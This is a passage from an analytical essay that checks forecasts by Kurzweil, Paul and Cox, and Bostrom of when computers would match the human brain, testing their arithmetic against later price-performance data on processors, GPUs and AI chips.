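which also gives 10^−5 in 1900 and 10^9.4 in 2000. Its doubling time falls from three years at the start of the century to 18 months at the end, both of them figures that Kurzweil himself used at one time or another. In 1950 it is about nine times higher than his formula, a small gap next to the 1,500-fold jump from Robinson to Colossus. By 2050 it is almost 300,000 times lower.

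The table compares these two curves with two straight lines that start from the same level in 2000. One keeps the doubling time that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. The other uses the average doubling time for the whole century, 2.1 years.

| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains | Brains per $1,000 in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 | 20 billion |
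| The gentler curve | 2031 | 2067 | 72,000 |
| Constant doubling every 1.2 years | 2027 | 2067 | 380,000 |
| Constant doubling every 2.1 years | 2047 | 2117 | 2 |

If growth keeps accelerating, $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain only four years sooner than if growth stayed at its 2000 rate, but it will buy that of all human brains eighteen years sooner. The forecast for 2049 therefore depends heavily on the curvature of the trend line, which can be estimated from the data much less precisely than its average slope.

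Kurzweil often compared current machines with the IBM 7094 he had used as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 2005 book he counts 24 doublings between that machine in 1967 and his own $2,000 computer in 2004, or one every 18.5 months. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says computation per dollar has grown a billionfold since his student days and "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". A billionfold gain is 30 doublings. These had taken about 17 months each, and repeating the gain in 25 years would require one every ten months. But a comparison between two machines gives only an average pace, so it cannot show that the pace was rising.

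Kurzweil's evidence for a doubling time of about one year around 2000 comes largely from components. His 2005 book reports that the price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years, while transistors became about a thousand times faster in thirty years, doubling in speed every three years. Together, these trends halved the cost per transistor switch every 1.1 years. Kurzweil thought this figure still understated the improvement in price-performance because it leaves out better processor design.

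However, a transistor that switches doesn't necessarily add to a computer's speed. The same book shows the speed of Intel's processors, in MIPS, doubling only every 1.8 years. Kurzweil also reports that MIPS per $1,000 doubled in about 400 days. Both can be true if the price of a processor halved roughly every three years.

### Twenty million billion calculations

Kurzweil's figure for the brain multiplies three estimates:

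100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

Kurzweil had used this estimate for years. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column (Kurzweil 1992), contains the same three numbers. Multiplying them assumes that every connection calculates at full speed all the time, and he called the result "conservatively high". It is close to the count of neural switching events that Moravec had rejected, and 200 times Moravec's own figure of 100 million MIPS, if one calculation in a neural connection counts as one instruction. By Kurzweil's formula, computing power would reach Moravec's figure for the brain in 2016.

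For the 2005 book, Kurzweil gathered estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of parts of the brain. Moravec's calculation from the retina gives 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need around 10¹⁴ cps. A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ cps for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. That is 10,000 cps per neuron, or 10¹⁵ cps for 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ cps to be cautious.

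The three results agree to within a factor of ten, but all are scaled up from specialised tissue. Two come from the early processing of sight and sound, where engineers already knew what the output should be. The third comes from a structure that, as Kurzweil writes elsewhere in the book, repeats a basic wiring pattern billions of times. None is based on the parts of the cortex that handle language or planning. Kurzweil's tenfold to hundredfold margin covers some of this uncertainty, but how much is unknown.

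In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calculates that a millionfold error in this figure would delay his forecast by only about 15 years, and a billionfold error by about 21. These delays are short because he assumes that growth keeps speeding up. With a steady doubling every year, the billionfold error would delay the forecast by 30 years.

### Knowledge, computing power and spending

The formula describes a curve, and Kurzweil also offered a model of why the curve should have that shape. It has three quantities. V is computing power per unit cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. The simplest version, in the notation of 2005, leaves spending out:

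V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

The constants c₁ and c₂ are to be fixed later, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Better knowledge makes better computers, which speed up the growth of knowledge. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which is ordinary exponential growth, like that of savings at a fixed rate of interest.

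Spending supplies the acceleration. Kurzweil assumes that it grows exponentially, N = c₃ × e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power in use, N × V. Then

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W

Knowledge still grows like savings, but the rate of interest now rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

where exp[x] means e to the power x. One exponential sits inside the exponent of another, so the growth is double exponential, as he claimed. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W and follows the same curve.

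The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but prints a different solution:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this is the same as Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), whose exponent grows with the square of time rather than exponentially. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas a double exponential's rises by the same percentage. If time runs from 1900 and both curves have the same level and doubling time in 2000, the printed solution is about 40 times lower than the double exponential by 2050 and about 300 billion times lower by 2100.

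The 2005 appendix has the correct solution. In the acknowledgements, Kurzweil thanks Paul Linsay for reviewing the book's mathematics. The mistake did not affect the dates, because he took them from the fitted formula, which really is a double exponential.

The model helps explain the shape of the curve but not its numbers. Kurzweil found 6, 3.4 and 11 by fitting a curve to old machines, not by measuring how much knowledge a dollar of computing produces. W has no unit and is not measured separately. Since V is proportional to W, the only sign that knowledge has doubled is that computers provide twice as much computing per dollar.

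Kurzweil's own figures conflict with the model's numerical prediction. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending, so both should rise by the same factor. Kurzweil's formula has the growth rate rising by a factor of 1.7 between 1958 and 2002. According to the 2005 book, the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 per cent a year over the same period, or by a factor of about 1,500. Inflation explains only part of that increase, and chip sales are a rough guide to spending on computation, but the mismatch is very large. To reconcile the two figures, new knowledge would have to become hundreds of times harder to gain as the industry advanced, and the model has no term for this.

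The 2005 appendix also derives a double exponential without including spending. In this version, knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W × ln W, because Kurzweil thinks the value of a network rises somewhat faster than its size. If the rate were proportional to W² instead, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. He rejects the W² version because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the trends so far fit a double exponential. He therefore used the trends to choose the model, so it did not predict them. An upward bend in the chart is also no evidence for this mechanism over the one that includes spending.

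### The factor of 100

The curve is harder to interpret because, according to the note in the 2001 essay, it switches to neural-network calculations in 2000. Kurzweil expected the hundredfold saving to come particularly from analog circuits. The 2005 book explains that one transistor can multiply two numbers if it represents them as continuous levels, while a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors. But analog circuits take a long time to design.

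The formula gives a smooth curve, which would instead jump in 2000 if Kurzweil had simply multiplied every figure from that year onward by 100. Comparing the curve with the figures he and Moravec published for ordinary computers shows how far above them it lies.

| Year | Ordinary computers, MIPS per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula, million cps per $1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
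| 1999 | 310 (Moravec's figures for the iBook) | 1,400 | 5 |
| 2004 | 2,000 | 26,500 | 13 |

The formula gives values roughly five to thirteen times those of ordinary computers both before and after 2000. Neural-network calculations cannot explain the gap in 1990, when the note does not yet apply, and the gap in 2004 is far smaller than a hundredfold. The factor does not visibly enter the curve at any point.

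Perhaps Kurzweil meant that machines would stay on the curve by moving to the cheaper kind of calculation. In that case the 2023 date applies only to hardware built for neural networks. A conventional computer would need 100 times as much computing power, which his formula predicts for 2029. He wrote that a factor of 100 was about six years of progress "today", but his formula makes it closer to eight years in 2000 and six in the 2020s.

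The 2005 appendix keeps the formula without the note. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil treats special-purpose chips as a separate gain of a factor of a thousand for repetitive work such as simulating a brain. If the curve already assumes cheap neural-network calculations, adding a gain for chips designed to perform them may count some of the saving twice.

### The dates from 1992 to 2024

Kurzweil's 1992 column gives the earliest date for matching the brain. He started from the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer that performed 128 million connection calculations a second, about 150 million times slower than his figure for the brain. He expected chips to hold twice as many computing elements every 18 months, each running twice as fast, which would make neural hardware four times as powerful. At that rate, it would become 150 million times faster in about twenty years, and a "personal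 neural computer" would match the brain's speed in 2012. Memory would only double every 18 months, so it would not match the brain's until 2019.

A fourfold gain every 18 months is a doubling every nine months, a pace that Kurzweil's 2001 formula does not reach until 2038. By 2001, then, he had become much more cautious about the near future. He had also lowered his expectations for 2040. In the 1992 column he predicted that a personal computer would simulate 10,000 brains at 10,000 times their natural speed, the equivalent of 100 million brains, while the 2001 formula gives about a million.

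By 1999 he had moved the date for one brain to 2019. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in an online collection of AI forecasts, quotes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as saying that a $1,000 device would roughly equal the human brain that year. In the text of the 2001 essay, personal computers match the brain "by around 2020", but the list derived from the formula gives 2023. For 2020, the formula gives only a seventeenth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

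*The Singularity Is Near* contains three dates for the same achievement.

| Work | Date for one human brain | What the date assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992) | 2012 for speed, 2019 for memory | a personal neural computer, with no price stated |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2019 | a $1,000 device |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) | around 2020 in the text, 2023 in the list | $1,000, with neural-network calculations |
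| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 2025 | a personal computer, read from the projected chart |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | around 2020 | $1,000, with special chips and idle computers on the internet |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), appendix | 2023 | $1,000, from the formula |

Kurzweil gave two arguments for moving the date from 2025 to 2020. He wrote that special-purpose chips would save about eight years. He also noted that at least 99 per cent of the computing capacity on the internet was unused, and that using it could improve price-performance by another factor of 100 to 1,000. But borrowing idle computers does not change how much computing $1,000 buys, and the gain would disappear if everyone tried to use them, because an owner can lend a computer to only one person at a time.

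The dates for larger amounts of computing power also vary within the book. Kurzweil writes that $1,000 will match a thousand brains by 2030, but then that it will buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, which is ten brains at his new figure of 10¹⁶. He adds in parentheses that the second amount rises to 10²⁰ cps if people use special chips and idle computers. His formula instead gives about 280 brains in 2030 and passes 10¹⁷ cps in 2025.

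Kurzweil used these amounts to set his best-known date, 2045, for what he calls the Singularity, a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030. At 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000, that would add 10²⁶ cps a year, equal to all human brains. He didn't think equality was profound enough, so he chose a later date. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's spending would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

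Kurzweil's appendix puts 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 in 2049, not the mid-2040s. In 2045 the formula gives about 40 times less, so a year's purchases would have about 25 million times the computing power of all human brains, rather than a billion times. That would still be immense, and the threshold of a billion was his own choice. The year 2045 therefore depends more on his judgement of how much computing power would count as a transformation than on the formula.

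Kurzweil predicts a separate date, 2029, for human-level intelligence in machines. According to the publisher's description of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the prediction dates from his books of 1999 and 2005. The date fits the reasoning in *The Singularity Is Near*, where the hardware arrives around 2020 and the software that reproduces the brain's functions about a decade later.

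## Paul and Cox's Beyond Humanity, and Bostrom's calculation of 1998

Like Kurzweil, Paul and Cox (1996) treated computers as the next stage of evolution. Their book, *Beyond Humanity*, described a twenty-first century in which machines are more efficient than people and people download their brains into them. The publisher's accounts of the book present a broad argument about evolution but give no measure of computing power, no growth rate, no estimate for the brain and no calendar date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, gave every number he used to calculate his dates in a paper he wrote the following year.

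### From Darwin to thinking machines

According to the publisher, Charles River Media (1996), Paul and Cox start from Darwin's insight that evolutionary change drives the living world, but think he failed to appreciate how deeply, or how soon, the evolution of science and technology would change human minds. The publisher places the issues the book raises in the twenty-first century, which is too wide a span to compare with Moravec's or Kurzweil's dates.

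Paul and Cox's backgrounds suit their argument. Paul studied dinosaurs, a group whose history is full of species replacing one another. Cox writes that he had run software companies since 1972, applying techniques such as genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem and "breed" from the best.

An argument from evolution can support a direction of change without establishing its speed. Natural selection has no standard rate, and it doesn't reliably favour more computation, since most species have small brains or none. Technology also evolves only while people pay for it. To predict a date, a forecaster needs measurements of machines, which Kurzweil supplied with his chart and formula.

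Kurzweil still relied on evolution to explain why the curve would continue. In *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, Lombardo (2023) summarises his view that the growth of computing follows from the growth of order in nature, and that computer circuits were evolution's way past the limits of neurons. Kurzweil therefore expected optical, quantum or molecular computers to take over when silicon chips reached their limits. Moravec based his 1998 forecast on past trends and on technologies already under development. This basis is more modest and easier to check, because engineers can test whether a particular device works, whereas someone who believes in a general law of evolution can always respond to a device's failure by pointing to the next one.

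Paul (2015), in *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, later made the case for thinking machines without relying on any trend in computing. He assumed that conscious minds obey the laws of physics and can run on something other than neurons, and then argued from the way technologies spread. Nobody could build a powered aeroplane in 1901, but a hobbyist can now build one in a garage. Scientists worked out the structure of DNA only shortly before Paul was born, and schoolchildren now do experiments with it. He expected ordinary information technology to become so sophisticated that building a thinking machine would not be very hard. He thought many people would then want to build or become one, and that laws against it would be futile.

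Paul welcomed this. He saw no reason why *Homo sapiens* deserved exceptional protection, since species come and go, and he advised people to avoid obsolescence by uploading their minds into computers. He granted that if the technology never works, artificial minds will be neither a problem nor a benefit. His conclusion therefore depends on the technology working, and he gave no date by which it might.

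Paul's claim about laws also depends on the price of the hardware. A government would struggle to watch everyone who owns a $1,000 computer, but it could watch the owners of a few machines costing $100 million each. Aeroplanes are a mixed precedent, because hobbyists build light aircraft in garages but not airliners. If the first thinking machines need the largest computers in the world, they could arrive well before his argument applies.

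### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom started from those largest computers in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he wrote in 1997, published in 1998 and extended with postscripts until 2008. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He thought it would follow soon after human-level AI, so he first estimated when a computer would have the power of one human brain.

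The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom took 18 months as the usual doubling time and 12 months as the pace in the most recent data. For the brain he used two estimates. The lower one, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was Moravec's figure from the retina. The higher one counts signals between neurons:

100 billion neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

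Bostrom treated each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. His method is close to Kurzweil's, but he assumed five times as many connections, half the signalling rate, and five operations per signal instead of one, so his total before rounding is 12.5 times Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶.

The lower target is 67 times the speed of the 1997 machine, about six doublings away. These take six years at the faster pace and nine at the slower, which gives 2004 or 2007. Bostrom gave the range as "between 2004 and 2008".

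Bostrom gave about 2015 or 2024 for the higher target, slightly later than his rounded figure of 10¹⁷ implies. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes 16 doublings, which would end around the start of 2014 or 2022. The unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ takes 17.3 doublings and gives 2015 and 2024 exactly, so he probably used that figure for the dates and rounded it only in the text. Readers can find and explain this small discrepancy because he printed his inputs.

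Bostrom considered one reason to raise the higher target. His count allows for one signal every hundredth of a second, but some neurons respond to timing about ten times finer. Accounting for this would multiply the target by ten and add three to five years to the forecast. He left the target unchanged because he thought his other inputs were too high.

Bostrom also checked whether memory would delay the machine. Like Moravec, he assumed that a computer would have one byte of memory for each operation per second, and that each synapse would need about one byte. A synapse passes on 100 signals a second, so a computer fast enough to simulate every synapse would have far more memory than it needed. Kurzweil's 1992 column had concluded the opposite, that enough memory would be available seven years after enough speed.

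The choice between the two targets depends on software. The lower one assumes the efficient programs Moravec had in mind, which reproduce groups of about 1,000 neurons without simulating each cell. Bostrom pointed out that if programmers must build a whole artificial brain before they can develop such shortcuts, the shortcuts will come only after human-level AI exists. The first human-level AI would then need computing power closer to the higher target, and the more efficient version would follow.

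Bostrom's dates for the necessary neuroscience are not quite consistent. In discussing the lower target, he wrote that the knowledge for such shortcuts might be available by 2004 to 2008. In the section on software, he offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for learning the brain's basic principles, which gives 2012. If that guess is right, hardware that meets the lower target would arrive about five years before anyone knew how to use it, even on the later of his hardware dates.

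### A supercomputer or a $1,000 machine

Bostrom and Moravec used the same estimate of the brain, yet Bostrom's earliest date is 2004 and Moravec's forecast is for the 2020s. Most of the difference comes from the price of the machine each had in mind. Bostrom reported that the US government had ordered a $94 million supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, twice as fast as the 1997 record-holder. At that rate, a machine equal to the record-holder would cost about $47 million, or 47,000 times Moravec's budget of $1,000. Computing power per dollar would have to double another 15.5 times for such a machine to fit that budget.

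The table applies this to both of Bostrom's targets. It uses his unrounded figure for the higher one and assumes the supercomputer's budget stays at $47 million.

| Target, operations per second | Doubling time | $47 million supercomputer | $1,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2004 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 2007 | 2030 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 12 months | 2015 | 2031 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 18 months | 2024 | 2047 |

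With a budget of $1,000, Bostrom's lower target gives 2020 to 2030, which is essentially Moravec's forecast. The choice of machine moves the date by about 16 years at the faster pace and 23 at the slower, while multiplying the brain estimate by 2,500 moves it by only 11 and 17 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree about brains and the growth of computing and still differ by two decades because one assumes a larger budget.

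The $1,000 dates may be slightly late, because supercomputers gave less computing per dollar than home computers did. The $94 million machine provided about 32 million operations per second for each $1,000. Bostrom also mentions a project to collect 10¹³ operations per second from 100,000 volunteers' computers, or 100 million from each. If such a computer cost about $1,000, it provided three times as much computing per dollar. Starting from home computers would make the dates in the last column about two years earlier.

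The right budget depends on what the forecast is for. Moravec wanted to know when artificial workers would make economic sense, and a worker that needs a $47 million computer would be too expensive. Bostrom wanted to know when someone could first create a superintelligence, which would require only one machine. A government or a large company might pay a great deal for that machine. In his postscript of 2000, he wrote that the relevant quantity was the computing power that, say, $100 million could buy.

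Bostrom did not assume that AI researchers would have the world's best computer. He thought they might have to wait up to another decade for a machine of the same power, depending on funding. Ten years at the slower pace is 6.7 doublings, enough to cut the price of a $47 million machine to about $460,000. At the faster pace, the price falls to about $46,000. Allowing for this wait puts a laboratory's budget between the price of the national supercomputer and that of Moravec's cheap machine. It also moves the latest date for the higher target from 2024 to 2034.

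Applying a doubling time to record-holding supercomputers is also complicated because a record can rise when chips improve or when somebody buys more of them, and only better chips make computing cheaper. Bostrom's main text defines Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed, while one of his notes proposes redefining it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He preferred that definition more firmly in 2000, when IBM was planning a supercomputer that would get its speed from a very large number of processors working together. The speed of a single processor is little guide to what a laboratory can do with such machines.

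### How long Bostrom trusted the trend

Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or roughly 2012. After that, he argued, forecasters would have to study what is physically possible, which can show what engineers could build if people wanted it but not when they will build it. Both of his dates for the higher target, 2015 and 2024, fall after this limit. He defended them by saying he knew of no direct reason for the trend to stop at fifteen years, a weaker claim than the one he made for the lower target.

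Bostrom's reasons for expecting growth until then were close to Moravec's. Computing had already survived several changes of technology, and engineers were working on stacked circuits, larger wafers, new materials and machines with many processors. But he also noted that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on microchip research and that this funding would level out sooner or later. In Kurzweil's model, by contrast, spending keeps growing and makes progress speed up.

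Bostrom tracked later hardware in postscripts. In October 1998 he reported an order for an $85 million machine capable of 10¹³ operations per second, nearly four times as much computing per dollar as the $94 million machine. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, which exceeded the lower target. The record had doubled about every 13 months since 1997, close to the faster of his two rates, though larger budgets may account for part of that growth.

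The higher target became less certain over the same years. In 1997 Bostrom wrote that the true figure for the brain could not be much above 10¹⁷ operations per second. His 2005 postscript describes Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10¹³ operations per second. He estimated that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ at this level of detail, although scaling up to his own count of 100 billion neurons gives ten times more. For a target of 2 × 10¹⁹, his original method gives 2021 or 2033 as the date when a supercomputer would reach it. Bostrom did not say that intelligence needs so much detail, and a working simulation would show only that this much computing power is enough.

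Bostrom never presented the hardware dates as predictions of when superintelligence would arrive. In the paper's abstract, he promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. In March 2008 he explained that he had deliberately chosen the word "case", since one could also make a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

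## How fast price-performance has grown since the forecasts

Computing power per dollar has kept growing since Moravec and Kurzweil published their forecasts, but more slowly than they expected. Around 2000 both men thought it was doubling about once a year. Most measurements of chips sold since 2005 give a doubling time of two to five years, and the latest estimate for AI chips is 1.7 years.

### Growth up to 2014

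According to AI Impacts, Nordhaus found that inflation-adjusted computing power per dollar grew by an average of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth was below 30 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 per cent from 1980 onwards, which implies roughly 60 per cent or more for the 1940s and 1950s. In Kurzweil's formula, growth rises steadily, from 37 per cent a year in 1940–1960 to 49 per cent in 1960–1980 and 67 per cent in 1980–2000. Nordhaus's figures also show faster growth at the end of the century, but not the smooth acceleration that a double exponential requires.

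Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar doubled every 1.7 years on average, and FLOP/s per dollar every 2.3 years. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two units don't overlap, so chance variation among the machines is unlikely to explain the difference. Growth in MIPS per dollar was also uneven, slowing in the 1970s and 1980s and then speeding up until the doubling time was about a year.

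The best support for acceleration after 1940 comes from a series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014. In that series, MIPS per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years between 1940 and 2000 and every 1.2 years between 2000 and 2014. But AI Impacts noticed that the series appeared to fall off sharply in its last few years and to contain only general-purpose processors.

These results are not fully independent, because Nordhaus, Kurzweil, and Muehlhauser and Rieber all relied on Moravec's table. Muehlhauser and Rieber did so through a data set by Koh and Magee. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate list of processor prices compiled by John McCallum. Their long-run average in MIPS is close to the others, which suggests that errors in Moravec's table haven't distorted the postwar slope much.

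The sources disagree on whether computing got cheaper before 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series shows computing power per dollar rising about 250-fold over 48 years, or 12 per cent a year, while Nordhaus found that it fell. Moravec's 1998 reading of his own chart implies growth of 19 per cent a year from 1900 to 1940, and Kurzweil's formula implies 24 per cent.

This disagreement matters because much of the bend in Kurzweil's curve comes from the contrast between early and later machines. In his formula, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.5 years in 1940. If computing power per dollar was flat or falling over that period, Nordhaus's single break around the Second World War fits the century's data better than a smooth curve does.

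### The slowdown after 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the economists Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to processors sold between 2000 and 2022 by matching chip prices to scores on the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs. Their tables give growth as percentages, but the numbers are base-ten logarithms multiplied by 100, so "19.5" means 0.195 orders of magnitude a year. After conversion, computing power per dollar grew by 57 per cent a year in 2000–2005, 23 per cent in 2005–2015 and 3 per cent in 2015–2022.

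The last figure corresponds to a doubling time of 21 years, which probably exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, which tests floating-point work on a single task at a time, the cost of computing rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and pandemic chip shortages may have contributed. On a benchmark that measures performance when a processor runs many whole-number tasks at once, price-performance improved by about 12 per cent a year, doubling every six years, which is still far slower than in 2000–2005.

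By then, however, much of the fastest progress was in graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. They were first used to draw images and, since about 2010, have increasingly been used for machine learning. Coyle and Hampton found that GPU computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. This growth slowed much less than it did for ordinary processors.

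The size of the slowdown across all computing depends on how much work moved to GPUs, which Coyle and Hampton could not determine without sales figures. They assumed that GPUs made up 1 per cent of use in 2006. If that share grew by 10 per cent a year, combined computing power per dollar doubled only every 16 years after 2015. If the share grew by 30 per cent a year, the doubling time was 3.6 years. Forecasting AI requires the figure for the hardware AI uses, so the average over all processors is of limited use here.

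AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* found that GPUs offered the cheapest computing available. Their peak speed per dollar for 32-bit numbers was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five. Benchmark scores and prices published by the company Passmark gave a tenfold gain every 12 years. The pace did not slow further between 2011 and 2017.

Grace (2017) acknowledged that these data were bad. Prices and speeds conflicted, and fixing one error often exposed several more. Such errors hardly affect a trend covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but they could easily obscure progress over six years at the new pace, which was only about half an order of magnitude. She concluded only that progress "tentatively looks slower than usual".

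The research institute Epoch AI found a faster rate using a larger data set, which merged two existing lists into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). The doubling time was 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month, which is closer to the AI Impacts estimate. It was 2.07 years for models that AI researchers commonly used, though Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster pace came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

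Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives similar doubling times, 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 for GPUs in general. Coyle and Hampton used Epoch's data, so their GPU results aren't separate confirmation, but they do add the break in 2015, which a single straight line fitted to the same data doesn't show.

### AI chips in the 2020s

Estimates for the chips in AI data centres depend heavily on what analysts count as price and computation. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate for leading data-centre hardware, equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI calculated the price of a chip by dividing the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the price includes the surrounding equipment.

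Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Chip performance per dollar*, leaves out the server and tracks what buyers spent. It covers 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025 and weights each by its sales. To compare chips that use numbers of different lengths, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers therefore shows no gain in performance.

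By this measure, computing power per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) still gives this rate.

Almost all of the gain came in the second half of the period. Computing power per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker. Twelve quarters with one changeover can't show whether the average growth rate will last. But a comparison over a longer period gives the same pace. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar as its P100 of 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years. This suggests that AI chips have improved at roughly the same rate for most of a decade, with no clear acceleration.

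Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for neural networks, has about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch prices the two companies' chips differently. For Nvidia's chips it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. For Google's it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for the Google chip.

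Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. In prices not adjusted for inflation, 16-bit computing power per dollar rose by 41 per cent a year and 32-bit by 31 per cent, giving doubling times of 2.0 and 2.5 years. 16-bit computing power per chip rose faster, by 62 per cent a year, but chip prices also rose by 15 per cent a year.

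The 16-bit figure includes the effect of two changes in what the chips can do. Nvidia's early GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speed. For chips from 2017 onwards, they counted tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers at once, which is the main operation in a neural network. Together, the two changes raised speed roughly tenfold. Epoch AI treats the gain from tensor cores separately and finds that the 16-bit speed of a chip grew by only 36 per cent a year. Neural networks get the whole gain, but other programs may get little of it.

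Memory has become cheaper much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar rose by only 9 per cent a year, doubling every eight years, and access speed by 8 per cent. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that a computer would have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Nvidia's B300 has 270 billion bytes and performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or nearly 17,000 for each byte. A forecast based on memory would therefore give much later dates than one based on speed. The Del Sozzo and Epoch series both end in 2025, so neither reflects memory prices in 2026.

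The boom in AI spending provides another test of Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. In Epoch's data, quarterly purchases of AI chips rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. If the growth rate had risen as much, a doubling time of two and a half years would have shrunk to about two months. As in the test using the semiconductor industry's revenue, the model predicts far too much acceleration. The test is rough, because research takes time to reach products and AI chips are only part of spending on computing.

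The table converts the main measurements to doubling times.

| Measurement | Period | What it measures per dollar | Main data | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | standard operations per second | largely Moravec's | 1.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | up to 2008 | MIPS | McCallum's processor list | 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | up to 2008 | FLOP/s | McCallum's processor list | 2.3 |
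| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | MIPS | largely Moravec's | 1.6 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2000–2005 | processor benchmark scores | SPEC scores and chip prices | 1.5 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | processor benchmark scores | SPEC scores and chip prices | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | processor benchmark scores | SPEC scores and chip prices | 21 |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | 32-bit FLOP/s, cheapest GPUs | Wikipedia | 3 to 5 |
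| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s, 470 GPUs | two merged GPU lists | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s, Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia documents, prices partly from Epoch | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | bit-operations per second, AI chips | Epoch's sales and price estimates | 1.7 |

### The case that growth is still accelerating

The essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that recent studies find slower growth because they cover short periods dominated by one technology. If Kurzweil is right that new technologies take over as old ones slow down, someone who measures only GPUs will see them slow down and miss the technology that replaces them.

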